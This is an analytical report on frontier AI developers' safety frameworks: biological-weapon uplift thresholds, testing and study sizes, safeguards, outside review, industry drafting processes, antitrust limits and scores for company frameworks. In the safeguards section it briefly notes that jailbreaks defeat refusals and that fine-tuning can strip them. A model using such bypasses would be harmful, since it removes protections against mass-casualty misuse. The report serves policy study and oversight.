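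The companies' thresholds for less skilled attackers, as they stood in May and June 2025, differ more than that summary suggests.

| Developer | Who gets the help | What they could then do | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Someone who isn't an expert in the subject | Reliably produce and deploy a CBRN weapon | Other publicly available research and tools |
| Anthropic | People with a basic technical background | Obtain, produce or deploy CBRN weapons | Online resources of 2023 |
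| Google DeepMind | An attacker with few resources | Cause a mass casualty event much more easily | Not stated in the threshold |
| Meta | Small groups with low or moderate skill | Carry out complex chemical and biological work | Existing tools, including other frontier models |
| Microsoft | A low-skilled attacker | Develop and deliver a known CBRN threat | Tools and information now available |
| OpenAI | Novices with a basic relevant background | Create known biological or chemical threats | Tools available in 2021 |

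Companies even differ on how serious the same kind of event is. Microsoft put a model in its top category, "critical", if it significantly helped a low-skilled attacker, while OpenAI put a model that helped a novice in its "high" category, which had another above it. Several companies also had separate thresholds for models that help trained experts create new and more dangerous agents, but the companies all agreed only on the threshold for helping less skilled people.

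All the thresholds depend on a word such as "significant", "meaningful" or "material". The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that developers must use their own judgement to interpret these words, and that this makes companies hard to compare. If a model cuts a novice's work from two years to 18 months, two careful companies might disagree about whether that is significant.

The developer in the example chooses a threshold like Anthropic's, with the online resources available in 2023 as the baseline. It counts the model's help as significant if novices with the model succeed at a set of laboratory tasks at least 10 percentage points more often than novices without it. No coalition recommends that figure, but the developer has to choose one, and it's better to do so before seeing the results.

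### Testing for the ability

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* describes three kinds of test, which give progressively more direct evidence and cost progressively more.

A relative assessment compares the new model with one the developer has already assessed. If the new model consistently scores lower on biology benchmarks than an older model that was safe without special safeguards, the developer can usually stop there. It can also stop if the new model is about as capable as one it made safe with certain safeguards, provided it uses the same safeguards again. In the example, the new model scores well above every earlier one, so the comparison cannot establish whether it is safe.

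A bottleneck assessment tests whether a model can supply the skills that experts think attackers lack. The testers use a version of the model with little or no training to refuse requests, because a refusal can hide an ability that an attacker could unlock. They also try to elicit the model's best performance, using the tools and prompts a real attacker would have. Testers commonly compare the results with expert performance. If novices using the model still do far worse than specialists on the key tasks, the bottleneck is probably still there. Here the model answers 55% of a set of laboratory troubleshooting questions correctly and specialists answer 40%, so the developer can't claim that lack of knowledge will stop a novice.

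Passing such a test is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. The experts may have picked the wrong bottleneck. An attacker could combine two models, one good at ideas and one good at practical detail, neither of which would cause alarm alone. A tool released six months later might also supply what the model lacked. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) discusses this problem for agents that can plan work and operate specialised biological software. The combination may have abilities that don't show up when developers test the agent and the software separately.

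The most direct test is a threat simulation. The developer recruits novices, gives half the model and the other half ordinary online resources, and has both groups attempt harmless tasks that resemble part of the real process. The difference between their success rates is the uplift.

### When the tests can't rule it out

Suppose each group has 50 novices. Five succeed without the model (10%) and nine succeed with it (18%). The measured uplift is 8 percentage points, just under the developer's threshold of 10.

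With groups this small, however, chance alone could produce a difference of that size. The usual 95% confidence interval runs from about −5 to +21 percentage points, so the model might not help novices at all, or it might triple their success rate. The developer would need roughly 290 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise from 10% to 18%. Recruiting and supervising that many people in a laboratory would take a long time, and the product team wants to launch this quarter.

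The Frontier Model Forum says that if a model gets past every bottleneck the experts can identify, developers may add precautionary safeguards or test further, for example with a threat simulation. It advises caution about negative results, since a small study can easily miss a real effect. It adds that developers may prefer to send too many models for deeper testing, because missing a dangerous ability is worse than running an unnecessary test.

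But "may" leaves the most important choice to the company. One developer could treat its model as over the threshold until it can show otherwise, while another could treat its model as under the threshold because 8 is less than 10. The first approach makes much more sense when the possible harm is this large and the evidence is this thin. The second also gives developers an incentive to run studies too small to find anything, because such a study can clear the model.

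In other ways, the novices' success rate overstates what a real attacker could do, because the simulation gives them a laboratory, materials and a clear goal, all of which an attacker would have to arrange. That might justify a somewhat higher threshold, but the developer should have allowed for it when choosing the number.

### Safeguards and the release decision

The second stage begins when the developer treats its model as over the threshold. The Frontier Model Forum sorts the available safeguards into five groups, and most developers combine several.

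One safeguard is to limit what the model knows, for instance by removing some texts on pathogens from its training data. This is hard to do without making the model worse at medicine, and a user can supply the missing information in a prompt. Another is to train the model to refuse dangerous requests. Users can get around refusals with jailbreaks (prompts written to defeat safeguards), and anyone who can train the model further can sometimes undo the refusals with a few dozen examples.

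The third group is automatic filters that scan requests and answers and intervene when something looks dangerous. The fourth controls access. For example, the developer might verify users' identities and let only approved biologists use the full model. The fifth helps people outside the company defend themselves through early-warning systems or research on defences.

The developer in the example chooses refusals, filters and identity checks, and then has to find out whether they work. Testers try each safeguard separately to locate weak points, and then all of them together, because safeguards that work alone can fail in combination. The developer can use its own staff for this, hire outside attackers or pay rewards to anyone who finds a flaw.

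Companies must then decide whether the residual risk, which remains after safeguards are applied, is acceptable. Their criteria for this decision are even looser than their thresholds. According to the Frontier Model Forum's June 2025 survey, OpenAI asked whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and Amazon asked whether they "appropriately mitigate" it. Meta's criterion depended on the planned release, since a model that is acceptable in a closed product may be unacceptable with open weights.

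Suppose the outside attackers get past the filters twice in three weeks, and the developer fixes both flaws. It then decides to sell access through the API, limit the most detailed biology answers to approved laboratories, and not publish the weights. This decision is defensible, but the test results didn't require it. Another company with the same results might hold the model back for another month, or decide that two successful attacks were few enough to drop the identity checks.

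The Forum recommends some separation between the people who assess a model and those who build it, and clear responsibility for the final decision. It also suggests that developers treat test results as valid for only a limited time, because users often find better ways to draw out a model's abilities within months of its release.

### Outside review

The developer could ask outside assessors to check its work before release. In its report on such assessments, the Frontier Model Forum distinguishes three purposes. Assessors can confirm the developer's own tests by repeating them, examining their design or reviewing the reasoning from results to decision. They can test the model with different methods to see whether the conclusion holds. They can also supply expertise or staff that the developer lacks.

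For this model, confirmation would be useful but not enough. A reviewer might notice that the groups of 50 were too small, or find a scoring error when repeating the test. But a reviewer who relies on the developer's method could miss a danger it was not designed to find. The Forum suggests that confirmation may be enough for models far from a threshold, and that models near or over one might also benefit from independent methods.

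The Forum sees outside assessment as a complement to internal safety work, not a replacement for it. Internal teams know their models better than anyone. As of August 2025, few outside organisations could assess models securely, and no technical standards existed to make their results comparable. But the developer chooses whether to have a review, who does it and how deep it goes, so the companies that most need an independent opinion can avoid getting one.

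Publishing the results would let more people check them, but detailed reports on biological tests could help an attacker or draw attention to the idea of an attack. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* therefore proposes three levels of disclosure: public, trusted experts only, and private. The risk of misuse is a sensible reason to withhold the test questions, but a poor reason to withhold the number of participants in a study or the size of the threshold, neither of which would help anyone make a weapon.

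### Thresholds on capability or on estimated risk

A developer could instead set its threshold on the risk itself, usually the probability of a harm multiplied by its severity. A risk threshold is appealing because it measures what people care about. Compute thresholds are a third option.

Suppose 100 people a year would attempt an attack with the model's help. The model raises each person's chance of success from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000, and a successful attack kills 100,000 people on average. The added risk is

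100 × (0.0001 − 0.00001) × 100,000 = 900 expected deaths a year.

If the limit were 500, the developer would have to add safeguards or hold the model back. A filter that stopped 90% of the attempts would reduce the figure to 90. A capability threshold can't show this reduction, because the model's ability is the same with or without the filter. It also doesn't account for whether ten approved scientists or a billion people can use the model. With a risk estimate, a government could set one limit for every company and weigh it against the benefits, much as regulators do for other dangerous technologies.

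Every number in this calculation is made up, and a real developer's numbers would not be much more reliable. If ten people tried instead of 100, the result would be 90 expected deaths, well under the limit. If 1,000 tried, it would be 9,000. The developer cannot find out which figure is right by testing the model, and a company that wants to launch can choose the convenient one without anyone being able to prove it wrong. For this reason, the Frontier Model Forum regards risk thresholds as very hard to use reliably, although it considers them the most direct measure. It found that capability thresholds are the most common kind for biology, as a compromise between what is relevant and what is measurable.

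Capability thresholds seem better for deciding when to examine a model more closely, because developers can test for them before release and fairly early in a model's life. They aren't enough for deciding whether to release it, and companies don't really use them that way. When a company judges that the residual risk is acceptable, it is estimating risk without writing down the numbers. Publishing a rough range and the assumptions behind it would be better. Even an estimate of "90 to 9,000" would show outsiders what the company was relying on.

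Both kinds of threshold also need a baseline, and the choice of baseline can matter more than the threshold itself. Suppose a company allows each model to raise novices' success rate by no more than 5 percentage points over the tools already available. It releases four models, each 4 points better than the last. Each passes, but together they raise the rate by 16 points. The Frontier Model Forum calls this "risk creep". The second model would have failed if the company had used a fixed 2023 baseline, because it would have been 8 points above it.

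The case for a moving baseline is that holding back a model does little good if an equally dangerous one is freely available. A company that is the only one keeping to the old standard may lose customers without making anyone safer. As of June 2025, Anthropic used a fixed baseline when it first assessed a model, but Anthropic and OpenAI allowed themselves to reconsider safeguards if a rival went ahead without comparable protection. Each promised to remain more cautious than that rival, and OpenAI promised to announce any such change publicly. Google wrote that its adoption of some measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

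These clauses are understandable, but they let the least careful developer lower the standard for everyone else. Being slightly more careful than a reckless competitor is still a low standard. The Forum suggests that companies commit to safeguards at least as strict as the current norm and share enough about their safeguards for others to know what that norm is.

### What the companies tell each other

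The Forum's members could already share some of this information under a March 2025 agreement, which their experts and lawyers took about a year to prepare. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three categories of information. Vulnerabilities are flaws in a model or its safeguards, such as a new jailbreak. Threats cover attempts to gain access to models or manipulate them, as well as information about the attackers. Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, for example in weapons development or hacking.

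If the developer in the example belonged to the Forum, it could warn the other members about the two attacks that defeated its filters, and they could check whether the same attacks worked on their own models. Without an agreement, company lawyers might well object, since competitors who exchange confidential information risk breaking antitrust law and giving away trade secrets. The agreement provides legal protections for the exchange, but it is voluntary, and nothing in the Forum's public description obliges a member to report a particular flaw.

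Only member firms could take part at first. This left out six of the 12 companies with published frameworks: Cohere, G42, Magic, Naver, Nvidia and xAI. An attacker whose jailbreak stops working on a member's model can try it on a model from outside the group.

The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 *Progress Update* reports that members had shared information in all three categories, including collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the agreement to produce guidance on how models should answer questions that could serve either research or an attack, and datasets for testing those answers. It planned to pilot sharing with companies outside the Forum, starting with other frontier developers.

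Outsiders currently have only the Forum's word that the exchange has improved safety. The update does not include the number of reports, an example of a flaw that a member fixed because of a warning, or how quickly information moved. Some secrecy is necessary because a public list of working jailbreaks would help attackers, but the Forum could publish totals and typical response times without revealing any jailbreaks.

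The agreement also does not replace telling the authorities when something goes wrong. The Frontier Model Forum's May 2026 brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response*, distinguishes incident reporting from information sharing. Incident reporting happens after an event, within a set period, and usually runs one way, from a company to a regulator. Information sharing can happen before any harm and can run in several directions. The Frontier Model Forum (2026) also describes how a developer might voluntarily tell a government agency about a new ability or early test results, and calls for clearer legal protection for companies that do so.

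### A framework for company boards

Most companies buy access to frontier models rather than train them, and they have different concerns from the developers. On 14 May 2026 the Partnership on AI published a draft Corporate AI Risk Assessment Framework for both these companies and those that build AI.

The draft is for boards, senior executives and staff in areas such as strategy, compliance and investor relations. Investors can also use it to decide what to ask a company. According to Partnership on AI's *Moving from Theory to Action in AI Risk Management*, the draft applies to the whole company, including suppliers and customers, and not to a single AI system. The Partnership describes its contribution as the substance of risk, meaning which issues to examine, and leaves the process to formal frameworks such as those from NIST and ISO.

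If the bank with the loan assistant buys the example developer's model, its directors will want to know whether the assistant gives customers wrong information or leaks their data, whether the bank depends too heavily on one supplier, and what happens to the staff whose work the assistant takes over. They won't run a laboratory study of novices. The Partnership cites companies that laid off workers because of AI and then had to rehire when the systems proved unreliable. That mistake would be expensive for a bank but would fall far below a frontier threshold.

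The two approaches use the word "risk" differently. In a frontier AI framework, it means danger to the public. Partnership on AI's *AI Disclosure Recommendations* (2026), a companion draft from July on what companies should report to investors and others, uses it for things that could affect the company's own prospects, such as its cash flow or cost of borrowing. The draft calls harm to people, society or the environment an "impact". To rank impacts, companies may consider how many people a harm affects, how severe it is and whether anyone can remedy it, which is close to the Forum's concern with scale and irreversibility.

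A company can use its risk assessment to decide what to disclose, though Partnership on AI treats assessment and disclosure as separate activities. One topic suggested in its corporate framework is which thresholds bring a problem to the board's attention or lead to public disclosure, but the Partnership doesn't set those thresholds. The Partnership's *Enterprise AI* describes the framework as still open for public feedback, and the Partnership has asked companies and investors whether the framework covers the right topics.

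## Who drafts the texts and who decides

Developers helped write most of these texts, and most of the texts leave the hardest decisions to developers. Critics think these facts are connected. Whether they are right depends a lot on procedure: who writes the draft, who can block a clause, who funds the work, and whether anyone who disagrees can publish their objections.

### Partnership on AI's public draft

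The Partnership on AI worked on its deployment guidance for almost two years, from December 2022, when it formed a steering committee, to November 2024, when it released the expanded edition. The Partnership says the committee's members came from the American Civil Liberties Union, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, IBM, Meta, the philanthropic investment firm Omidyar Network, and research institutes in Canada, the US and the UK.

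From April 2023 the Partnership consulted a wider group of experts, and in July its board heard from specialists in fields such as labour and civil rights. The first version came out in October. Anyone could comment on it for about 12 weeks, until 15 January 2024. Partnership on AI (2023) expected to publish an update that spring, but the expanded edition did not come out until November.

The October announcement named 11 institutions whose people had contributed. Seven were companies that build AI models, counting Google and Google DeepMind separately, and the other four were research centres or policy non-profits. The list, which was not complete, included no human rights group or trade union.

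The Partnership publishes the guidance under its own name, so no company has to endorse it. Its announcements don't describe a vote or a formal veto. A company that disliked a clause would have to argue against it, or it could leave and withdraw its funding.

The announcements include no dissent, as is usual for press releases. The launch came with eight messages of support. Esha Bhandari of the ACLU came closest to expressing a reservation. She began by saying that updated regulation was urgently needed, then called the guidance "a critical contribution."

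### The Frontier Model Forum's members

Member companies supply the Frontier Model Forum's money, its whole board and much of its expertise, so only they can block its texts. The Forum doesn't mention a round of public comment like the Partnership's in its account of this work.

The Forum discloses more about disagreement than the Partnership does. Its June 2025 report printed the companies' differing thresholds side by side. But these are differences between finished policies, and outsiders would not know if a member had objected to a draft of the report.

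### The Dumfries House Principles

The Dumfries House Principles took 11 weeks to produce, nearly all of them in private. King Charles invited AI leaders to Dumfries House, an estate in Scotland, on 17 September 2026. In *King Charles's AI guest list, and what it is not for*, Stan (2026) relayed a Politico report that the King planned to invite about 30 senior industry figures, along with government ministers. A royal official told Politico that the King would listen and not offer his own views. But he urged his guests to keep AI under human control, according to *King Charles’s AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI* (Constantin, 2026).

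The Ditchley Foundation organised the September meeting that led to the Dumfries House Principles, then developed the text in confidential talks with participants. *The Dumfries House Principles on Artificial Intelligence published* (D'Cruz, 2026) lists participants from civil society, government and the technology sector. The public accounts do not show who proposed which words. The foundation published the principles on 4 December, and the King held a reception for the contributors at Buckingham Palace.

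The first of the ten principles is that AI is "an essential engine of human progress". The next ones call for prudence at the frontier, service to people and the environment, accountable power, and human accountability "where stakes are ultimate". The principles cover the physical world as well as the digital one. Under the principles, AI should be safe, honest and transparent by design, and people should share its benefits and burdens fairly. The last two concern fulfilling work and wider access to education.

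Thesis9's *Are the King’s ‘Machina Carta’ AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) relays a Politico report that the text lists more specific "practical implications" under each heading. For example, people should be able to appeal to a human when AI plays a part in the most consequential decisions about health, justice, education or security. Someone could check compliance with this clause, but most of the work of providing appeals would fall on the hospitals, courts and schools that use AI, not on the companies that drafted the text with Ditchley. The document also warns that data centres built without community engagement may not be politically sustainable, which is good advice but closer to a forecast than a duty.

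Reports conflict on whether any company signed. *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* (LaCasse) cites the BBC for a list of "signatories" that includes Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft. KBY Technologies' *Dumfries House Principles* relays an AI Weekly report that no firm formally signed and that royal sources called the companies' involvement "voluntary support". *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI* (Faisal, 2026) describes a five-page text without a list of signatories. Ditchley's announcement doesn't list any either, so "supported" is probably the right word. The difference matters because a company later accused of breaking its promise could reply that it never made one.

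Ditchley's announcement also doesn't mention who paid for the process. The foundation relies partly on companies for funding, and its *Philanthropic, corporate and institutional support* describes them as possible "intellectual and financial partners". Its accounts for 2023–24 put donations at £1.047 million, and the donors included Microsoft, whose staff later contributed to the principles. But it also received a legacy worth about £75 million that year, so it can risk displeasing a donor.

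As for dissent, the King said there had been "robust debate, and on occasion, disagreement". The public doesn't know who disagreed or about what.

| | Partnership on AI | Frontier Model Forum | Dumfries House Principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the text | The Partnership, with a steering committee and working groups | The Forum, with experts from member firms | Ditchley, in talks with participants |
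| Who can block it | No published veto, but companies can withdraw | The board, on which only member firms sit | No published rule, but companies can withhold support |
| Who pays | Companies and philanthropies | Member firms | Not stated |
| Public comment | About 12 weeks | None described | None described |
| Published dissent | None with the launch | Differences between members' own policies | Only that some disagreement occurred |

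### The capture argument

The usual criticism of such procedures is that companies capture them. It has a few steps:

1. Companies have more staff and information than the other drafters.
2. Drafting by consensus lets companies block terms that would cost them a lot.
3. Civil society groups that take part lend their good names to the result.
4. So the text serves the companies, while it appears to serve everyone.

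The best-known case is Access Now, a digital rights group that resigned from the Partnership on AI in October 2020 after about a year as a member. In *We just became a member of the Partnership on AI*, Access Now had argued that ethical principles could "only be a first step" and that binding safeguards had to follow. Its resignation letter gave three main reasons: civil society's role in the Partnership was shrinking; Access Now had not found that the Partnership changed member companies' attitudes or got them to consult civil society systematically; and members disagreed so widely that the Partnership's publications were no use to a group that wanted red lines and an outright ban on facial recognition that enables mass surveillance.

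Terah Lyons, then the Partnership's executive director, replied that changing an industry takes time and that the organisation had been running programmes for only two years. She told VentureBeat (*Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI*, 2020) that corporate members had already made some "incremental choices" because of their involvement, such as Facebook and Microsoft taking part in a deepfake detection challenge that the Partnership oversaw. She also mentioned work on fairness and transparency but declined to name the companies it had influenced.

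That reply is weak evidence. Joining a research competition takes a large company very little effort, and nobody can check whether an unnamed firm changed its mind. But Lyons had a point about time, since a year is a short trial for any standards process. Access Now also gave two kinds of reasons. Its complaint about the shrinking role for civil society concerns procedure, while its demand for a ban is a disagreement about substance that it might have lost even in a fair forum. The ACLU also campaigned for bans on facial recognition, and it was still working with the Partnership three years later.

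### How well the argument holds up

Companies know more about their own models than other coalition members do, and they can assign staff to a working group for months. But they aren't always the majority. VentureBeat reported that by 2020, more than half of the Partnership on AI's 100-odd members were non-profits or civic groups. These members can also bring knowledge that companies lack. For example, a civil liberties lawyer who has represented someone wrongly arrested after a bad facial recognition match knows things about the technology that its engineers may not.

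The claim about blocking is harder to test, because the final text doesn't show which clauses were blocked. Facial recognition comes closest to a test. By 2020 the ACLU, Amnesty International and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, all members, had led or supported bans, while Amazon and Microsoft, also members, were among the best-known vendors. The Partnership published an educational guide and took no position. Lyons said it decided case by case where it could have the most impact, which may well be true, but a company veto would have led to the same guide.

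The Partnership opposed the use of algorithms to assess defendants before trial, but this probably cost the big technology members little, since they weren't known for selling such tools. The living wage for data workers in the 2023 guidance is better evidence that the Partnership can take positions that cost its members money. It kept that clause even though model developers pay for the labour, directly or through contractors.

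Suppose strictness runs from 0 to 10, with current practice at 2. Companies would accept anything up to 4, and civil society groups want 8. If everyone has to agree, the text will end up between 2 and 4. The civil society groups can also veto it, but that leaves everyone at 2, which suits the companies far better than the groups, so an equal right to block doesn't give them equal power. Still, 4 is better than 2, and if the groups removed the companies' veto and wrote an 8, the companies could ignore it because the text is voluntary. Companies therefore have a veto over any voluntary text, whether or not they take part in drafting it. The drafters can change how far companies are willing to go, for instance by threatening to ask for a law.

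Influence can also begin before drafting, with the choice of topics, since no one needs to veto a text that was never started. In 2024 Kevin Wei and three colleagues published interviews with 17 experts on corporate influence over US AI policy, and 15 of them named agenda-setting as a channel. The interviews concerned government policy and recorded experts' beliefs rather than measured effects, but the idea also applies to coalitions. Lyons said in 2020 that the Partnership had neither produced research nor formed a steering committee on AI's role in concentrating power in technology companies. The Partnership did, however, set up a project on sharing AI's economic benefits more widely.

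There is good evidence that companies value the names of other participants. When the 2023 guidance came out, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft praised the fact that both industry and non-profits had worked on it, and Francesca Rossi of IBM urged policymakers to learn from the process. The Dumfries House text had a different source of prestige. Andrew Rogoyski of the Surrey Institute for People-Centred AI, quoted in ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026), thought that the palace's prestige and Britain's independence helped persuade the companies to take part.

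This credit also gives the other participants some leverage. A group can withdraw its name, as Access Now did, and critics can cite a text against the companies that praised it. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind valued the Dumfries House initiative because "it looks beyond regulation", according to AsiaOne's *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026). Thesis9 reported that Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, also welcomed the principles but told the BBC that companies can't go on acting as though they alone decide what happens.

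Even if all its premises are true, the capture argument also depends on what suits the companies being bad for everyone else, which is often not the case. No developer wants its model to help someone make a biological weapon, so companies have little reason to weaken their own guidance on preventing it. The argument is much stronger for measures that cost money or give outsiders power over a release, such as minimum access for auditors, publication of test results, or a score at which a launch must stop. The texts also tend to be vague about these measures, and immature measurement methods explain only some of that vagueness.

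### Texts written without companies

Leaving companies out of the drafting also has drawbacks. Drafters who have never run a large model may ask for tests that don't work or records that nobody keeps. Companies may also ignore a text they had no part in, particularly if nobody can punish them for it. If a draft is open to comment, people outside the original group can still improve it.

In one documented case, public comments on the 2023 version of the Partnership's guidance led to the 2024 measures for companies that adapt, host and build on open models. This is weak evidence against capture, because the large providers had little reason to resist a change that spread the work among more organisations. A comment that made providers accept a burdensome duty they had opposed would be much stronger evidence, but the Partnership's account of the revision doesn't include one.

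The Toronto Declaration of 2018, led by Amnesty International and Access Now, is stricter than the Partnership's guidance on some points. It says a company should not deploy a system in a setting where the risk of discrimination is too high or the company can't reduce it. It also says governments should avoid "black box" systems in high-risk settings, and people whose rights a system violates should have an effective remedy. The Partnership's guidance includes human rights assessments and feedback channels, but a provider can carry out the assessments, set up the channels and release the model anyway. The declaration doesn't define "too high", just as companies don't define "significant". It also has no checklist for releasing a model, so an engineer would find it much less useful than the Partnership's guidance.

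In June 2021, after leaving the Partnership, Access Now joined Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and other groups in an open letter calling for a worldwide ban on facial recognition and similar technology that enables mass surveillance. More than 170 organisations signed. The Partnership could hardly have published that letter, because its members included vendors of the technology.

Such texts can matter even if no company adopts them, because their main audience is legislators and the public. Amazon and Microsoft announced temporary halts to sales of facial recognition to US police in June 2020, during mass protests over racial justice. The Partnership had taken no position, so outside pressure seems a more likely cause than its guidance. But the companies could choose when to end the halts.

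For its AI code of practice, the EU had independent experts write the drafts while companies and civil society groups commented. This way, drafters can use what companies know without needing the companies' consent to each clause.

### What rivals may lawfully agree

Competition law also shapes these texts, since many of the drafters are competitors. In the US, Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union has a similar rule. Companies can usually share safety research, agree on how to measure a danger and publish guidance that each is free to ignore. They take a much bigger legal risk if they agree on matters they would otherwise compete over, such as prices, launch dates or which suppliers to boycott.

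Antitrust law may prohibit rival AI companies from agreeing to delay their launches, even though this is the obvious way to stop them from cutting their testing short. Such an agreement would keep products off the market, and it may be illegal even if its purpose is safety. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, which the society had defended by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe structures. The Court held that if competition itself is the danger, Congress has to make the exception.

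Companies that share a standard can also agree not to exceed it. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler, in technical meetings, not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler avoided a fine by revealing the cartel. AI developers who agreed not to test more thoroughly than the common minimum could face the same accusation.

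Companies that capture a standards body can face antitrust liability. Many states and cities wrote one private association's electrical code into law. In 1980 makers of steel electrical conduit recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against allowing rival plastic conduit in the code. They won by 394 votes to 390. In 1988 the Supreme Court ruled that the steel makers were not immune from antitrust liability.

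The safest course is for each company to make its own decisions. That may be one reason the Frontier Model Forum describes its members' thresholds and doesn't set a common one, although the members might not agree on one anyway. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a standard is also unlikely to break the rules if participation is open, the procedure is transparent, compliance is voluntary and access is on fair terms. The Partnership's public comment period fits those conditions better than a members-only process or confidential talks. A body that punishes companies for non-compliance, as the industry's planned standards authority might, would lose some of that protection.

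## Whether companies do what the frameworks ask

Adherence involves four questions that are easy to confuse, and a company can do well on one and badly on another: whether it signed the framework, whether it published the document it promised, whether that document is strong, and whether the company follows it.

xAI signed the Seoul commitments in 2024 and published a draft framework in February 2025 and a final version that August. The final version was weak, scoring 16% in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). In July, xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card, which describes a model and its test results. This seems to have broken xAI's commitment to share evaluation results. Grok 4 also exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyber abilities, and the final version no longer contained them.

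Anyone can answer the first two questions in an afternoon, but the other two take much more work. Besides the 12 companies with published frameworks, Stelling and colleagues named six that had promised one but not published it: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. Alibaba and DeepSeek had neither signed nor published.

### How strong the documents are

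Stelling and colleagues did their study at SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management. They drew up 65 criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and sorted them into four equally weighted areas. They scored each company on each criterion at 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. Two researchers assigned the scores and two others reviewed them. "We may consider" earned less than "we will". The researchers scored only the framework itself, not research papers or model cards.

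Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33% and G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, at 24%. Cohere scored lowest, at 8%, and the median was 18%. SaferAI helped write G42's framework, as the study discloses.

| Area | What it covers | Median | Highest company score | Score for copying the best company on every criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | Listing known dangers, looking for new ones, tracing paths to harm | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% |
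| Risk analysis and evaluation | Deciding how much risk is acceptable and setting thresholds | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 39% |
| Risk treatment | Security, safeguards and monitoring | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% |
| Risk governance | Who decides, who checks and who reports | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% |

One criterion is whether the company has defined, at least in words, the most risk it will accept in each area of danger. Meta got 75%, the top score, because it lists the catastrophic outcomes it must prevent, such as widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud. xAI got 50% because it gave figures for misuse (more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage) but nothing for loss of control. Google DeepMind got 10% for referring to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining the phrase.

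Two stricter criteria ask for probabilities as well. Meta got 10% on one of them, for hoping that the field would get better at quantifying risk, and 0% on the other. The three count equally:

(75 + 10 + 0) ÷ 3 ≈ 28%

This makes up 80% of Meta's score for setting a risk tolerance. The other 20% depends on how the company chose its tolerance, for instance whether it consulted the public, and Meta got nothing for that:

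0.8 × 28 + 0.2 × 0 ≈ 22%

Setting a tolerance is worth 35% of risk analysis and evaluation. The remaining 65% is for turning the tolerance into thresholds that someone can measure, where Meta got 29%:

0.35 × 22 + 0.65 × 29 ≈ 27%

Averaging this with Meta's 23% for identification, 20% for treatment and 15% for governance gives a total of 21%.

The original 75% therefore contributed less than two points to the total. If the scorers had chosen 50%, Meta would have lost about 0.6 points. A few judgement calls of that size could reverse the order of Anthropic and OpenAI, so a one-point gap means very little. They couldn't explain the gap between 34% and 8%, though. The choice of what to count matters more. Meta beats Google DeepMind here, 21% to 20%, while AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that covers more than frameworks, gives Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

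The companies did relatively well at describing how they decide whether to develop or release a model, with ten of the 12 scoring at least 50%. They did very badly at looking for dangers that nobody has listed yet, where nine scored zero and none scored more than 10%. The median score for measures against loss of control was 6%. All 12 scored zero on promising to let outside evaluators write up their findings without interference.

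Some of these gaps are easier to excuse than others. Nobody knows how to prove that a very capable model will stay under control, so immature science partly explains the thin plans for that. But a company can promise not to edit an evaluator's report, or appoint an internal auditor, without any scientific advance. Seven of the 12 frameworks scored zero on internal audit.

Stelling and colleagues calculate that a company copying the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. They take this as a sign that stronger commitments are feasible, which seems right. But for 16 of the 65 criteria, the top score came from outside the five developers the study counts as leading in capability. Companies further from the frontier may find it easier to make promises because they face less pressure to carry them out.

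The benchmark is also demanding by design, since nuclear operators have had decades to develop their methods. A score of 18% doesn't mean a company manages risk 18% as well as a power station. How much the low scores matter depends on what a framework is for. A phrase such as "may consider" is harmless in a document that helps staff work out a new procedure, but it gives a regulator almost nothing to enforce.

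### When companies rewrite their promises

Companies can revise their frameworks, and they should when they learn that a test was badly designed. But they can also remove a promise just before it becomes burdensome. Stelling and colleagues compared the old and new frameworks of two companies that made updates during the study.

| Company and versions | Earlier text | Later text |
|---|---|---|
| xAI, February to August 2025 | Outside red teams will test safeguards | xAI "may" give outside teams or agencies unredacted versions of its publications |
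| xAI, February to August 2025 | Notify law enforcement immediately | "May notify" law enforcement |
| Google DeepMind, version 2.0 to 3.0 | AI research threshold with an example: twice the 2020–2024 rate of progress | "Substantially accelerating from historical rates" |
| Google DeepMind, version 2.0 to 3.0 | Three named councils oversee decisions | An "appropriate governance function" |
| Google DeepMind, version 2.0 to 3.0 | No clause on competitors | A small increase in risk relative to competitors can help justify a release |

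Google DeepMind announced version 3.0 in September 2025 under the title *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*. The title is partly fair, because the new version added a threshold for models that could manipulate people on a large scale, but it also made several existing commitments less precise. An early version of OpenAI's framework provided for a "dedicated workstream" to find new kinds of risk, but the later version that Stelling and colleagues graded scored zero on that.

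Anthropic has both tightened and loosened its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, according to the change log it publishes. In March 2025 it added a threshold for models that could help a moderately resourced state programme develop weapons of mass destruction. In May it narrowed a security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, about a week before releasing the first model held to that standard. In February 2026, version 3 removed the company's commitment to pause on its own if it couldn't make a model safe enough.

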